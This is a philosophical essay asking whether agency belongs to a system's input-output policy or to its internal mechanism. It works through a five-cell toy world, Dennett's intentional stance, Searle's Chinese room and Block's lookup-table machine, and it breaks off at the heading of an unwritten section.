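# Is agency a property of input-output behaviour, and does it survive when inputs are removed?

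## What does it mean to call a function an agent?

An agent, in the broadest sense, is something that can act. Philosophers use the term mostly for people, biologists extend it to much simpler organisms, and computer scientists apply it to robots and chess programs. These uses roughly share the idea that an agent selects its actions based on its inputs to bring about some outcome. A thermostat measures the temperature and switches the heating on or off, which keeps the room near 20 degrees. A stone rolling downhill also ends up somewhere, but it doesn't select any actions.

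One description of a system lists its output for each input. Mathematicians call this list a function. Another description explains how the system produces each output, including the steps it takes and the stored information it uses. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether agency is a property of the function or of the machinery that computes it.

Sources also disagree about what an agent is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the standard conception ties action to intention, and the standard theory explains intention by the mental states that cause the action, yet some beings seem to act without being capable of intentional action. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) observes that AI researchers usually require much less. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) work from an account in which an agent has a boundary,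 is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that whether a system meets any of these conditions depends on choices the observer makes beforehand. For example, they describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees. An observer can say that this is its goal and will never see it fail, so fitting some goal is too weak a test of agency by itself.

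### Functions and programs

A function assigns exactly one output to each member of a set of inputs, called its domain. In set theory, a function is just its pairs of input and output. Two functions are therefore equal when they have the same domain and give the same output for every member of it, as *Domains and Rules* (2018), a mathematics page from the University of Pennsylvania, proves. For example, x + x and 2x are the same function over the whole numbers. One formula uses addition and the other multiplication, but both give the pairs (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 6) and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* (2012) contrasts this notion with another, on which a function is a rule for getting from input to output. On that notion, x + 1 and (x + 2) − 1 might well count as two functions, since their rules differ. Here "function" always means the pairs.

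Functions with different domains are different functions, even if they agree wherever both have a value. For example, (x² − 9)/(x + 3) equals x − 3 except at x = −3, where the fraction has no value. The fraction is a *restriction* of x − 3, because its domain is a subset of the domain of x − 3 and it gives the same outputs on that subset. Conversely, x − 3 is an *extension* of the fraction. A function has only one restriction to a given subset of its domain, but it has many extensions, because the added inputs can take any outputs.

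A program is a set of instructions that a machine can run, and many programs can compute the same function. Insertion sort and quicksort, for example, compute the same function because both turn any list of numbers into the same sorted list. Given the list 4, 1, 3, 2, insertion sort works from the left and puts each number in its place among those already handled, so the sorted part grows from 4 to 1, 4, then to 1, 3, 4 and finally to 1, 2, 3, 4. Quicksort picks one number as a pivot, say 3, splits the rest into smaller numbers (1 and 2) and larger ones (only 4), sorts each group the same way and joins the pieces. On a thousand different numbers in reverse order, insertion sort makes 499,500 comparisons, while quicksort with randomly chosen pivots needs about 11,000 on average. Mukund (2004) uses sorting in *The (untyped) lambda calculus* to make the point that input-output pairs leave out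 the difference between an efficient method and an inefficient one. Speed is a property of programs. A function may have a fastest program, as *Behavior versus structure* notes, but it has no slowest one, since a programmer can always add pointless steps.

Most people would place the algorithm, or method, between the function and the program. In an example from *Galois Theory of Algorithms* (2010), Ann and Bob each write their own version of mergesort, another sorting method, and the result is two programs but one algorithm. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no exact definition of "same algorithm" can capture what people mean by it. For example, Euclid found the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeated subtraction and textbooks use division with remainder, but both methods are called Euclid's algorithm. Quicksort can also be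 changed gradually, by taking as its pivot the median of three numbers from the list, then of five, then of seven. No single step looks like a change of method, but by the time the sample is the whole list, finding the median is practically as hard as sorting. If agency depends on method, it will be somewhat vague too. This need not rule out the view, because some methods, such as insertion sort and quicksort, are clearly different.

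### Policies

The function relevant to agency is the *policy*, which gives a system's action, or its probabilities over actions, for each input or history of inputs. Histories matter because a system with memory may respond differently to the same input on two occasions. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* calls this function the agent function and distinguishes it from the agent program, which runs on a physical machine and produces the actions. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* uses the more neutral word "policy" to cover things that may or may not be agents.

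We have to decide where a system ends before we can write down its policy. Abel and colleagues discuss a learning program that contains a neural network and a random number generator, where an observer could draw the boundary around the whole program or around the last few layers of the network. If the boundary includes the generator, the policy gives probabilities, but if the generator is outside, its numbers count as inputs and the same hardware may have a deterministic policy.

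Describing a system's input-output behaviour also requires deciding whether timing counts. In Russell and Subramanian's scheme, the policy specifies what the system does at every instant, and a system that is still computing outputs "no action". Their example is a chess program that searches every line of play to the end. It would pick the best move in any position, but it would lose on the clock under tournament rules, so its policy differs from that of an ideal tournament player. Similarly, quicksort and insertion sort are not equivalent if the time at which they return an answer counts as part of the output. Whether two systems "do the same thing" therefore depends on what we choose to include among the inputs and outputs.

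Once that choice is made, two systems are in *total match* if they respond the same way to every possible input, including inputs nobody has tried. They then have the same policy.

### Behavioural and structural criteria

A behavioural criterion is a test of agency that depends only on the policy, so systems in total match pass or fail it together, whatever their internals. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, offer one formal version. Part of the appeal is that very different machinery can serve the same end. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, point out that two systems can both seek cheese in radically different ways, which is no problem for a test that ignores internals. A behavioural criterion is still compatible with inspecting them. *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* holds that people care about a range of possible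 behaviours in goal-directed systems, but grants that inspecting the internals is probably the only practical way to find out what a system would do. On this view, the internals are evidence of agency but not what agency consists in.

A structural criterion depends on how the system computes its policy. The working hypothesis in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* is that this structure has three parts. A world model predicts how the environment will change in response to actions, a planning module proposes actions and runs them through the model, and a representation of the system's values picks out the preferred result. The mechanism has to use the world model; it is not enough that an observer could reconstruct one from the policy. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) similarly contrasts thermostats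 with animals and learning systems, because a thermostat merely reacts and has no internal process for weighing alternatives. Even when the right structure is present, it can be hard to recognise. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained a further classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, and they conclude that goals leave no unique signature in the weights. Toy classifiers are weak support for that conclusion because they don't pursue anything, but the result does count against the hope that an agent's structure will be obvious on inspection.

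### A line of five cells

A very small world helps to keep the argument honest. Five cells lie in a row, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, and a system occupies one of them at a time. At each step it observes the number of its cell and then goes one cell right, goes one cell left or stays. A move past either end leaves it where it was. The goal is cell 3, and the system has this policy:

| Cell (input) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
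|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action (output) | right | right | stay | left | left |

The system reaches cell 3 within two moves from any starting point and stays there. By the rough idea above, it looks like a very simple agent.

The word "behaviour" covers three different things, and this world is large enough to distinguish them. *Observed behaviour* is the record of what a system did. If the system starts in cell 1, the record is right, right, and then stay at every later step. The system never enters cells 4 and 5. Since three actions are possible in each of those cells, nine policies fit the record, and some of them would move the system away from the goal if it were ever in cell 4.

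The *policy* includes the entries for cells 4 and 5 whether or not the system ever gets there. Much of the case against behavioural criteria applies to records but not to policies. *Behavior versus structure* warns that agent-like behaviour on some inputs need not carry over to others, whereas an agent-like structure would ensure that it did. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* adds that outside circumstances may keep a system from doing what it otherwise could. Both points are sound reasons to distrust a short record, but neither counts against a criterion that covers every possible input, because the policy already includes the missing cases. An opponent of that kind of criterion has to argue that two systems could give the same output for every possible input and still differ in agency.

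*Effects* are what happens to the surroundings. Russell and Subramanian write effects(f, E) for the sequence of states that an environment E goes through when the function f drives it. Effects depend on both f and E. If someone crosses the wires to the motor, the output "right" moves the system left and "left" moves it right. The system then ends up jammed against the left end if it starts in cell 1 or 2, and against the right end if it starts in cell 4 or 5, even though its policy has not changed. Different policies can also have the same effects, as all nine policies that fit the record from cell 1 do when the system starts there.

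*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* identifies agent behaviour by its effects, namely how a policy steers the states of many environments. A single environment may not be enough to identify an agent. In some of Rajcic and Søgaard's variations on a mouse in a grid with cheese, the cheese is missing, or a black hole replaces it and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. Every course of action then leads to the same result, so the effects can't distinguish pursuit from aimless wandering.

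### Two questions about one policy

Strictly, only a system can be an agent, so calling a function an agent is shorthand for a claim about the systems that have it as their policy. The weak claim is that at least one of those systems is an agent, and the strong claim is that all of them are. Under a behavioural criterion the two claims are equivalent, because systems with the same policy are either all agents or all non-agents. Under a structural criterion the weak claim can be true while the strong one is false. For example, a planner that computes the function might be an agent, while a lookup table that only retrieves a stored output for each input gives the same answers without being one.

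Two questions can now be put exactly. Let π be the policy of some agent, with domain D.

- **The matching question.** Another system also has the policy π, with the same domain D and the same output for every input in it. Must that system be an agent?
- **The restriction question.** Let S be a smaller, non-empty set of inputs drawn from D, and let π|S be the restriction of π to S. Is π|S still an agent's policy?

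The answer to the restriction question could be no even if the answer to the matching question is yes. Restricting π to S leaves the remaining outputs unchanged, but π|S has a smaller domain, so it is a different function and may lack some of π's properties. For example, the function x² over the integers gives the same output for some pairs of different inputs, since 2 and −2 both give 4. This is a property of the function, because any program that computes x² will show it, but it disappears when the domain is restricted to 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. Other properties, such as never giving a negative output, survive any restriction. A claim about all inputs stays true when some are removed, but a claim that certain inputs exist can become false if those inputs are removed. Selecting actions in the light of inputs seems to require that there exist at least two inputs that get different actions,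 so there is reason to suspect that agency could be lost in the same way.

Answering no to the matching question does not imply a no to the restriction question either. Being brass is not a property of functions, since a brass calculator and a plastic one can compute the same sums, yet a brass calculator stays brass however many of its keys someone tapes over. If agency depends on mechanism, it might likewise survive the loss of inputs. But then we can't answer the restriction question without knowing the mechanism, and π|S specifies only the remaining outputs. The calculator may still have its original mechanism, or someone may have replaced it with a simpler one that handles only the keys still in use.

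## If a system matches an agent on every input, must it be an agent too?

The case for answering yes to the matching question fits into four lines:

1. Whether a system is an agent depends only on its policy.
2. Systems A and B have the same policy.
3. A is an agent.
4. Therefore B is an agent.

The conclusion follows from the premises. We can grant the second and third premises, because we can pick any agent as A and imagine a B that matches it on every input. So anyone who thinks B might not be an agent has to reject the first premise.

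The argument doesn't support that premise. The premise means that any two matching systems are either both agents or both not, so it already contains the conclusion and a good deal more. The reasoning also works in reverse, since if some B that matches A is clearly not an agent, then either A isn't one or the first premise is false. The best-known candidate for such a B is Ned Block's imagined machine, which only retrieves stored replies.

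### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett gives the best-known defence of something like the first premise. In *True Believers* (1981), he distinguishes three ways to predict what a system will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will do what its designer meant it to do. People can tell when an alarm clock will ring, for example, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the *intentional stance*, we treat the system as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, and then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

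A chess player usually has many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are any good. If we assume that the opponent wants to win, we can expect one of those moves, whether the opponent is a person or a computer whose program we have never seen.

Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". He writes about belief and desire more than agency, but *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) extends the idea to AI systems and proposes debating how much sense it makes to consider a system an agent, instead of whether it "is" one. Dennett's thesis connects to the first premise because two systems with the same policy do the same things with the same probabilities in the same surroundings. Any beliefs and desires that predict one will therefore predict the other equally well.

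One worry is that everything will count as an agent. Dennett notes that we could describe the lectern in front of him as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there, which correctly predicts that it will stay put. He answers that we already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose the belief and desire to fit, so they added no predictive power. The same answer applies to Abel and colleagues' broken thermostat, because we learn nothing from its supposed goal beyond the setting we had already noticed.

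Robert Nozick raised a harder objection. Suppose Martians knew physics so well that they could predict every human movement from the motions of particles. They would no more need the intentional stance to predict us than an engineer needs it to predict a thermostat, so it might seem that for them we wouldn't be believers. Dennett replies that they would miss a real pattern. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, countless other finger movements and vocal cord vibrations would have had the same effect on the market, and a Martian who tracks only particles doesn't see what these have in common. In another example, a woman learns by phone that her husband is bringing his boss home within the hour, and asks him to pick up some wine. A human listener can predict that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian has to calculate every turn and touch of the brakes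 to make the same prediction, and would be baffled by the listener's success. Dennett concludes that we can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it works is an objective fact. That seems right, although the verdict may still vary with the observer's choice of boundaries and goals.

Two comments on jbkjr's post concern the difference between a system's record and its policy. Rohin Shah points out that a good fit with past behaviour doesn't explain why a system should stay predictable in circumstances unlike any we have observed. This matters a great deal to anyone forecasting what an AI system will do, but it is an objection only to judging a system by its record. Chris Leong describes a metal ball that looks purposeful because a magnet controls it. The ball's record may look like an agent's, but its inputs are the forces acting on it, and its policy is to roll whichever way they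 push. A ball that was seeking a goal would correct for a shove in the wrong direction. If anything here seeks a goal, it is the ball together with the magnet and whoever moves it.

A more sympathetic critic raises a stronger objection. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests that explaining behaviour by goals is justified only when no single mechanism covers the same range of behaviour. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many sensory inputs, and physiology is unlikely to reveal anything common to all and only those cases. What they share is that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide some. In a simple thermostat, one mechanism explains every case, so talk of wants seems to add little. This condition is attractive, but accepting it means giving up the first premise, because whether one mechanism covers a range of behaviour depends on what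 is inside the system. Two systems could therefore have the same policy while only one of them met the condition.

Dennett does expect a system's behaviour to reveal something about its internal structure. He imagines giving a thermostat an eye that can recognise shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy its own fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition would make its internal structure vastly more complicated. Engineers also find that a ten per cent increase in what a system must handle can make it larger by orders of magnitude, so brains must have some very efficient way to represent the world. He thinks a language-like code in the brain is a good guess, but he insists that this is an empirical hypothesis. For him, people's behaviour is enough to show that they have beliefs, whether or not that hypothesis is true.

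### Differences that never show

Another defence of the first premise is that an inner difference can't matter if it never affects behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, an article on a thought experiment about understanding, describes how critics make this point with imaginary zombies, which talk and act exactly as people do but have no conscious experience. Predators, mates and fellow members of the tribe couldn't have told zombies from people, so natural selection couldn't have favoured either. If "real" understanding is what zombies lack, it makes no difference to anything we use language for. One could say the same about the agency supposedly missing from a system that does everything an agent would do in every possible situation.

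This is more persuasive about consciousness than about agency. We can't detect a zombie's lack of experience by examining its brain, but a programmer can read two programs and see that only one of them searches through possible plans. Similarly, quicksort and insertion sort return the same sorted lists, but we can detect the difference in method by counting their comparisons. Anyone who calls such differences irrelevant has to assume that only behaviour matters to agency, which is the premise in dispute.

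Functionalists define mental states by what the states do, not by what they consist of, but much of what they care about happens inside the system. Functionalism therefore gives less support than it may seem to the view that matching an agent's behaviour is enough for agency. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Georges Rey rejects the comparison with behaviourism, which treats the mind as a black box, and holds that functionalists care how a system does things. Rey sketches a "modest mind" that perceives, draws inferences, and decides on the basis of its goals and its representations of the world. He doesn't think a system must be thinking just because it passes the Turing test, Alan Turing's proposal that a computer counts as intelligent if it can pass for human in written conversation.

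Functionalists do treat a system's material as irrelevant. In a case from Zenon Pylyshyn, chips replace a person's brain cells one after another, and each chip has the same input-output function as the cell it replaces. The person goes on talking as before. David Chalmers finds it implausible that a basic mental property could disappear during a change like this. The case supports ignoring the material, but not the method, because the chips also keep the cells' connections, so the new brain has all the organisation that a structural criterion could require.

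Another argument that behaviour is enough starts from the fact that everyone credits other people with agency, though hardly anyone has inspected another person's brain. If behaviour is enough in their case, consistency seems to require that it be enough for B. But we also know that other people have bodies and brains like ours and grew up much as we did, and we may know nothing of the kind about an unfamiliar machine.

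### A test by company

Computer scientists have had a more practical reason to ignore a program's internals, which may be unknown or extremely complex. In *A Multiagent Treatment of Agenthood* (1999), Huhns and Singh proposed judging a program by how it behaves around other programs. The tester imagines two copies of a program in one environment. The program passes if each copy behaves differently when the other is present than it does alone. The copies have to act as if they were aware of each other, so slowing each other down by sharing a processor isn't enough.

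One system that passes is the Distributed Vehicle Monitoring Testbed, a group of programs that track vehicles through sensors. Programs with overlapping areas cooperate to confirm sightings, and programs with adjoining areas piece together a vehicle's path, so adding a program changes what the others do. Spreadsheets fail, and so do some programs that people were already calling agents. For example, a program that finds web documents for a user will find the same documents when a second copy joins it, and the user will get two of each.

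The more careful version compares histories, which are sequences of states of the environment. The tester works out which histories are possible with one copy and which with two, looks for a difference in the resources relevant to the task, and checks that a change in the environment alone couldn't have caused it. The criterion is behavioural because systems with the same policy allow the same histories in both arrangements and so get the same result.

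The system on the line of five cells fails the test. If a second copy joins it, each still reads only the number of its own cell and walks to cell 3. The copies might get in each other's way if a cell has room for only one, but Huhns and Singh exclude that kind of interference. The result looks wrong as a verdict on agency in general, because a system that can't sense others of its kind could still be very good at reaching its goal. The test measures sociability. Huhns and Singh describe it as a filter rather than a definition, and say it may be neither necessary nor sufficient, although they also suggest using it as a sufficient condition.

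Even that use requires an assumption, which they state, that the environment can't fake the existence of other agents. A policy responds to inputs, whatever their source. If a recording of a negotiator's messages could arrive in the same way as live messages, the policy would respond to both identically.

### The Chinese room

The most famous argument against judging minds by behaviour is about understanding. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) argues against what he calls strong AI, the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things and that its program explains how people understand them. He doesn't object to using computers as tools for studying the mind. His main example is a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man is served a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. When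 asked whether he ate it, most people say no, although the story doesn't include this detail. Schank's program could give such answers by using stored information about restaurants.

Searle imagines that he is locked in a room and knows no Chinese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching symbols by their shapes and choosing which symbols to hand back. Unknown to him, they call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call the rules a program. Eventually the rules are so good, and he follows them so well, that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories in the ordinary way. From outside, his answers in both languages look equally good, but he understands the English and none of the Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle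 concludes that it doesn't understand Chinese either.

Searle had already tried the Chinese room argument on AI researchers, and his paper answers their objections. Many of them grant that the man doesn't understand Chinese but point out that he is only one part of a system, which also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols. According to this *systems reply*, the whole system understands. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, even outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. If someone insists that a subsystem in his head understands it, Searle responds that the only grounds for saying so are the right inputs and outputs with a program in between, and he disputes that those are enough. He adds that his stomach can also be described as processing information, and nobody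 wants to say that it understands anything.

This answer is weaker than Searle makes it sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Jack Copeland's point that something inside a person's head might understand even if the person doesn't, much as parts of the brain solve the equations for catching a cricket ball. David Cole considers what happens when the people outside ask more personal questions, such as "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers won't describe Searle, and they will express memories and opinions that he doesn't have, so if anyone in the room understands Chinese, it is someone else. Neither argument proves that the room understands, but both show that the man's failure to understand doesn't rule it out.

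The *robot reply* puts the computer inside a robot, with a camera to see through and limbs to move, so that its symbols connect with the things they stand for. Searle first observes that adding these causal relations with the world concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough. Then he imagines himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he gives out drive the motors, but he doesn't know this and just follows his rules. Jerry Fodor accused him of a fallacy, because the example may show that a connection running through a man in the robot's head is the wrong kind to give symbols meaning, but it doesn't show that all causal connections are.

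Others propose a program that simulates, synapse by synapse, what happens in the brain of a Chinese speaker. Searle finds this *brain simulator reply* odd coming from supporters of AI, since strong AI was supposed to explain the mind without studying the brain. He then imagines the man operating water pipes instead of handling symbols. The man looks up which valves to open, each connection corresponds to a synapse, and the right answers come out at the far end. Searle says neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the simulation copies only the formal pattern of the firings and leaves out the brain's power to cause mental states. In the original room, we could rely on the man's report of what he understood. Here he only turns taps, so the reader has to rely on an intuition that plumbing can't understand. That intuition is weak evidence, because someone could have the same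 intuition about brain tissue and be wrong.

According to the *other minds reply*, we know only from their behaviour that other people understand things, so we must judge computers in the same way. Searle answers that the problem is what he attributes to other people when he says they understand, which is separate from how he finds out that they do. A doctor may diagnose an infection from a rash and a fever alone, but the infection is still distinct from its symptoms. Searle also denies that behaviour is all we go by. We credit dogs and apes with mental states partly because we can't otherwise make sense of what they do, and partly because we can see that they have eyes, noses and skin like ours. This answers the objection as it stands, but it leaves him with a difficulty about creatures whose bodies are unlike ours. He allows that Martians might have minds even if their brains contain different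 stuff, and he calls this an empirical question, but he doesn't explain how anyone would settle it.

### From understanding to agency

Searle comes close to discussing agency when he considers a robot that behaves just like a person. He grants that we would find it irresistible to credit the robot with a mind if we knew nothing more about it. But if we learned that a man inside produced all its behaviour by shuffling symbols according to rules, Searle thinks we would regard the robot as "an ingenious mechanical dummy". He argues that only the man has any intentions, and the man "doesn't intend to move the robot's arm".

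On philosophy's standard conception of agency, acting requires intention, so a system without intentions performs no actions and isn't an agent. On that conception, the Chinese room argument applies to agency almost unchanged, and so do the objections to it.

Much less carries over to the thinner notion of agency that AI researchers use. A man inside a system couldn't discover whether it selects its outputs in pursuit of a goal by examining his own thoughts. In 1948 Turing described a "paper machine" for chess, a set of written instructions that a person could carry out without knowing the game. The operator isn't trying to win and need not even know that the symbols are chess moves. But if the instructions are good, an opponent who assumes that nothing on the other side is trying to win will probably lose.

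The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines Searle inside a giant robot that smashes much of Tokyo while he works through his notebooks. He isn't guilty, because he isn't the agent committing the acts, so either something else is the agent or there is no agent. The second option isn't absurd, since earthquakes ruin cities without an agent, but it is harder to accept than the claim that nobody in the original Chinese room understands Chinese. The robot's policy would distinguish it from an earthquake, because the policy determines how it responds to its inputs, for example whether it walks round obstacles and changes course when its target moves.

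The original room also probably doesn't match a Chinese speaker completely. Rey notes that a speaker senses and acts in the world, which an isolated room can't do. Dennett later objected that a system as slow as the room wouldn't be practically intelligent, because in a changing environment it couldn't work out what mattered in time to fend for itself. Tim Maudlin denies that slowness rules out thought, and he seems to be right about understanding. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we wouldn't conclude that we had never understood our own languages. Timing matters more for agency, because policies in Russell and Subramanian's sense include it. Someone who spends an afternoon looking up the right response to "Watch out!" has a different policy from someone who jumps aside. A counterexample to the first premise would therefore have to be the robot version of the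 room, running at full speed.

### Why no program is enough

Searle's argument doesn't fit neatly with the view that agency depends on how a system computes its policy, though people who hold that view may want to cite him. He claims that no program, whatever its principles, is sufficient for a mind. He warns readers not to take him as merely observing that two machines can give all the same answers and yet work in different ways, which he writes "is not the point at all".

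A program could have a world model, a planning module and a representation of values, the three parts in the working hypothesis of *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*. The man in the Chinese room can run this program by hand too. For each set of symbols he might hand out, he looks up what would happen next in one book and a score for that result in another, then hands out the symbols with the highest score. He doesn't know what any of the results are, and he doesn't want any of them. If the Chinese room shows that an agent's policy isn't enough for agency, the same reasoning shows that its program isn't enough either.

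The positions differ on how to classify three systems with the same policy: a computer that plans, a computer that retrieves stored answers, and a man who runs the planning program by hand, as fast as necessary. Under a behavioural criterion, either all three are agents or none is. A criterion based on the program's structure separates the computer that retrieves answers from the other two. On Searle's view, running a program is not enough to give any of the three intentions of its own behind its outputs, but a living brain with the same policy could have them because of its biology.

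So an opponent of the first premise who relies on the Chinese room has to look for agency in the causal powers of physical material. Searle doesn't identify these powers, saying only that brains have them and that any other machine with a mind would need equivalent ones. An opponent who thinks agency depends on planning and world models needs a different argument against the first premise, and also a reply to Searle.

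### Literal and as-if agency

Searle acknowledges that people talk about machines as if they had minds, saying that an automatic door knows when to open because of its photoelectric cell, or that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature. He considers this natural, since our tools are extensions of our purposes, but he takes it to be metaphor and holds that the door literally understands nothing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes the seeming understanding of a computer that only simulates thought as "just as-if".

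*Intentionality* is the technical term for being about something, as a belief about hamburgers is about hamburgers. Jafarov (2019), in a dissertation on Searle, lists three kinds: intrinsic, derived and as-if. A person's belief has intrinsic intentionality. A written sentence has derived intentionality, because it really does mean something, but only because people interpret it. As-if intentionality is not real intentionality, as when we say a door "wants" to let you in.

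An as-if agent is a system that behaves as some goal and set of beliefs would recommend, whatever happens inside it. Whether a system meets this definition depends only on its policy, so any system that matches an as-if agent on every input is one too. Searle could accept this argument about as-if agents, but he must reject the same argument about literal agents. The dispute is therefore partly about which of the two the word "agent" should name, and someone who wants to predict or control a machine may have little use for the literal sense.

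Searle and Dennett disagree about whether there is a further literal fact to argue about. Searle says that the line between minds and other things must be intrinsic to them, or else any observer could count hurricanes as mental and people as not. He also holds that if a theory implies that thermostats have beliefs, that alone makes it false, though he admits he gives no argument for this. Dennett thinks we could never finish separating real believers from those we merely treat as believers, except by decree. He thinks a thermostat and a person differ only in degree, though enormously.

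Searle's favourite analogy doesn't help him much here. He says a computer simulation of a rainstorm gets nobody wet, so we have no reason to suppose that a simulation of understanding understands. He makes the same point about lactation, since no simulation of it produces milk. But because these simulations don't produce water or milk, they don't show that something could match the real thing's outputs and still fall short of it. A machine that turned grass into milk whenever a cow would do so would be making real milk.

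### The thermostat on a web page

Another objection to the first premise doesn't involve minds. Suppose a thermostat switches a heater on when the temperature is below 20 degrees and off otherwise. A programmer puts the same rule on a web page, where a visitor types in a temperature and the page displays "on" or "off". Both systems perform the same computation. But the thermostat keeps a room warm, and it is at least natural to describe it as pursuing that goal, whereas hardly anyone would describe the page that way. If the thermostat has even a little agency and the page has none, agency can't depend only on the function from inputs to outputs.

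One answer is that the two systems have different policies. The thermostat takes in the air temperature and sends a current to the heater, while the page takes in typed digits and displays a pattern on a screen. On this description they are not a total match, so they don't refute the first premise. But this answer makes total match much rarer. For instance, a robot and a perfect copy of it in a simulated world would no longer match, because the robot moves metal arms and the copy only changes numbers in a computer's memory.

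The alternative is to count "19 degrees, on" as the same pair in both systems and revise the premise, so that agency depends on both the policy and what its inputs and outputs connect to. This is a fairly small concession, because under the revised premise agency still doesn't depend on anything inside the system, and the matching argument still holds as long as B has A's connections to the world as well as its policy.

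Dennett's own account allows for such connections. He says a thermostat's control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone attached it to different devices. One of its states is about a particular boiler only because the mechanism is wired to that boiler. More complicated systems suit fewer settings. His improved thermostat, which recognises shivering people and buys fuel, would be of little use for driving a train, and almost no other surroundings would suit a system as complex as a person.

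The objection is therefore most convincing for very simple systems. To turn a person's policy into a web page, visitors would have to type in everything the person sees, hears and feels from moment to moment, and the page would display the muscle movements to make. If the visitors also carried out those movements, the page would again control a body. Likewise, a visitor to the thermostat page who types in the room's real temperature and does what it displays will keep the room near 20 degrees.

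Tests based only on structure face the same objection. A route planner searches a map for the best way from A to B, yet most people think of it as a tool, because all it does is display directions. Inside a driverless car, the same search would look much more like part of an agent. It is also not obvious that a system needs a connection to the world to be an agent, even if it needs one to act at this moment. Someone completely paralysed by illness still has goals and can still make plans, even though none of them leads to movement. We are confident of this because of what goes on inside the person. Nothing comparable goes on inside a thermostat after its wire to the heater is cut.

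## Is a lookup table that behaves like an agent an agent?

Someone who thinks agency depends on planning needs an example of a program that does everything an agent would do but clearly isn't one. The Chinese room doesn't help, because it also counts against programs that plan. The usual candidate is a lookup table, which stores an output for each input or history of inputs. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a table large enough to carry on a conversation. He was arguing about intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason at all, so his argument needs some adjustment before it applies to agency.

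### A machine with every answer ready

Block first strengthened the behavioural definition of intelligence that he meant to attack. The simplest version, that a machine is intelligent if it passes the Turing test, depends too much on the judge. Some judges are too easily impressed. Joseph Weizenbaum's early program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father" and giving stock responses, yet his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Other judges might reject an intelligent machine because its style seemed mechanical. Block therefore dropped the judge and granted that we could specify in behavioural terms which replies are sensible. He also replaced the tendency to reply sensibly with the capacity to do so, because people who are paralysed or pretending to be stupid can be intelligent without showing it. On the resulting definition,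 a system is intelligent in conversation if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. The definition is about a system's policy rather than its record, since it covers remarks that nobody will ever make.

The behavioural definition of intelligence is hard to refute with the usual objection that behaviour can be faked. An actor can behave as if in pain without being in pain, so the behaviour isn't enough for pain. But it is difficult to see how anything could give intelligent replies to every possible remark without being intelligent. Block offers his machine as an example of something that could.

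Suppose a conversation lasts an hour. People can type only so many characters in that time, so the number of possible conversations is finite, though enormous. Programmers list the ones in which the second speaker's replies make sense and store the list on a machine's tape. When a judge types a sentence, A, the machine picks at random a stored conversation that begins with A and prints its second sentence, B. If the judge then types C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B, C and prints its fourth sentence. It continues this way until the hour is up.

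In another version the programmers build a tree. They write one reply to each possible opening remark, then one reply to each thing the judge might say next, and so on. To keep the replies consistent, they can imagine what a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say. Block's later chapter *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* renames her Aunt Bubbles and gives some examples. If the judge types "Explain general relativity", Aunt Bubbles might suggest asking her nephew, the professor. If the judge types a row of x's and y's, she might answer that her nephew warned her about weird messages.

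Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". It can reply sensibly to anything, so this capacity is not sufficient for intelligence, and the machine is unintelligent because of how it produces its replies. He calls the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing behind it *psychologism*. This view allows that intelligent beings may think differently from us. If we traded, argued and watched films with Martians for years and then found that their minds worked on different principles, it would be crude chauvinism to decide that they had never been intelligent. Psychologism requires only that at least one kind of processing be unable to produce intelligent behaviour, and Block's example is searching a list of ready-made conversations.

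Block and Searle therefore draw different conclusions. Block's machine, which Frank Jackson later nicknamed the Blockhead, is meant to show that behaviour alone isn't sufficient for intelligence, but the right behaviour produced by the right program might still be. Block says in a note that he would count some systems as intelligent even if a person inside them did all the symbol manipulation, and that what matters is whether the causal relations among their states mirror those among ours. Searle denies that any program is sufficient. Someone who thinks the planner is an agent and the table only imitates one can accept Block's argument without accepting Searle's.

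### An hour-long match

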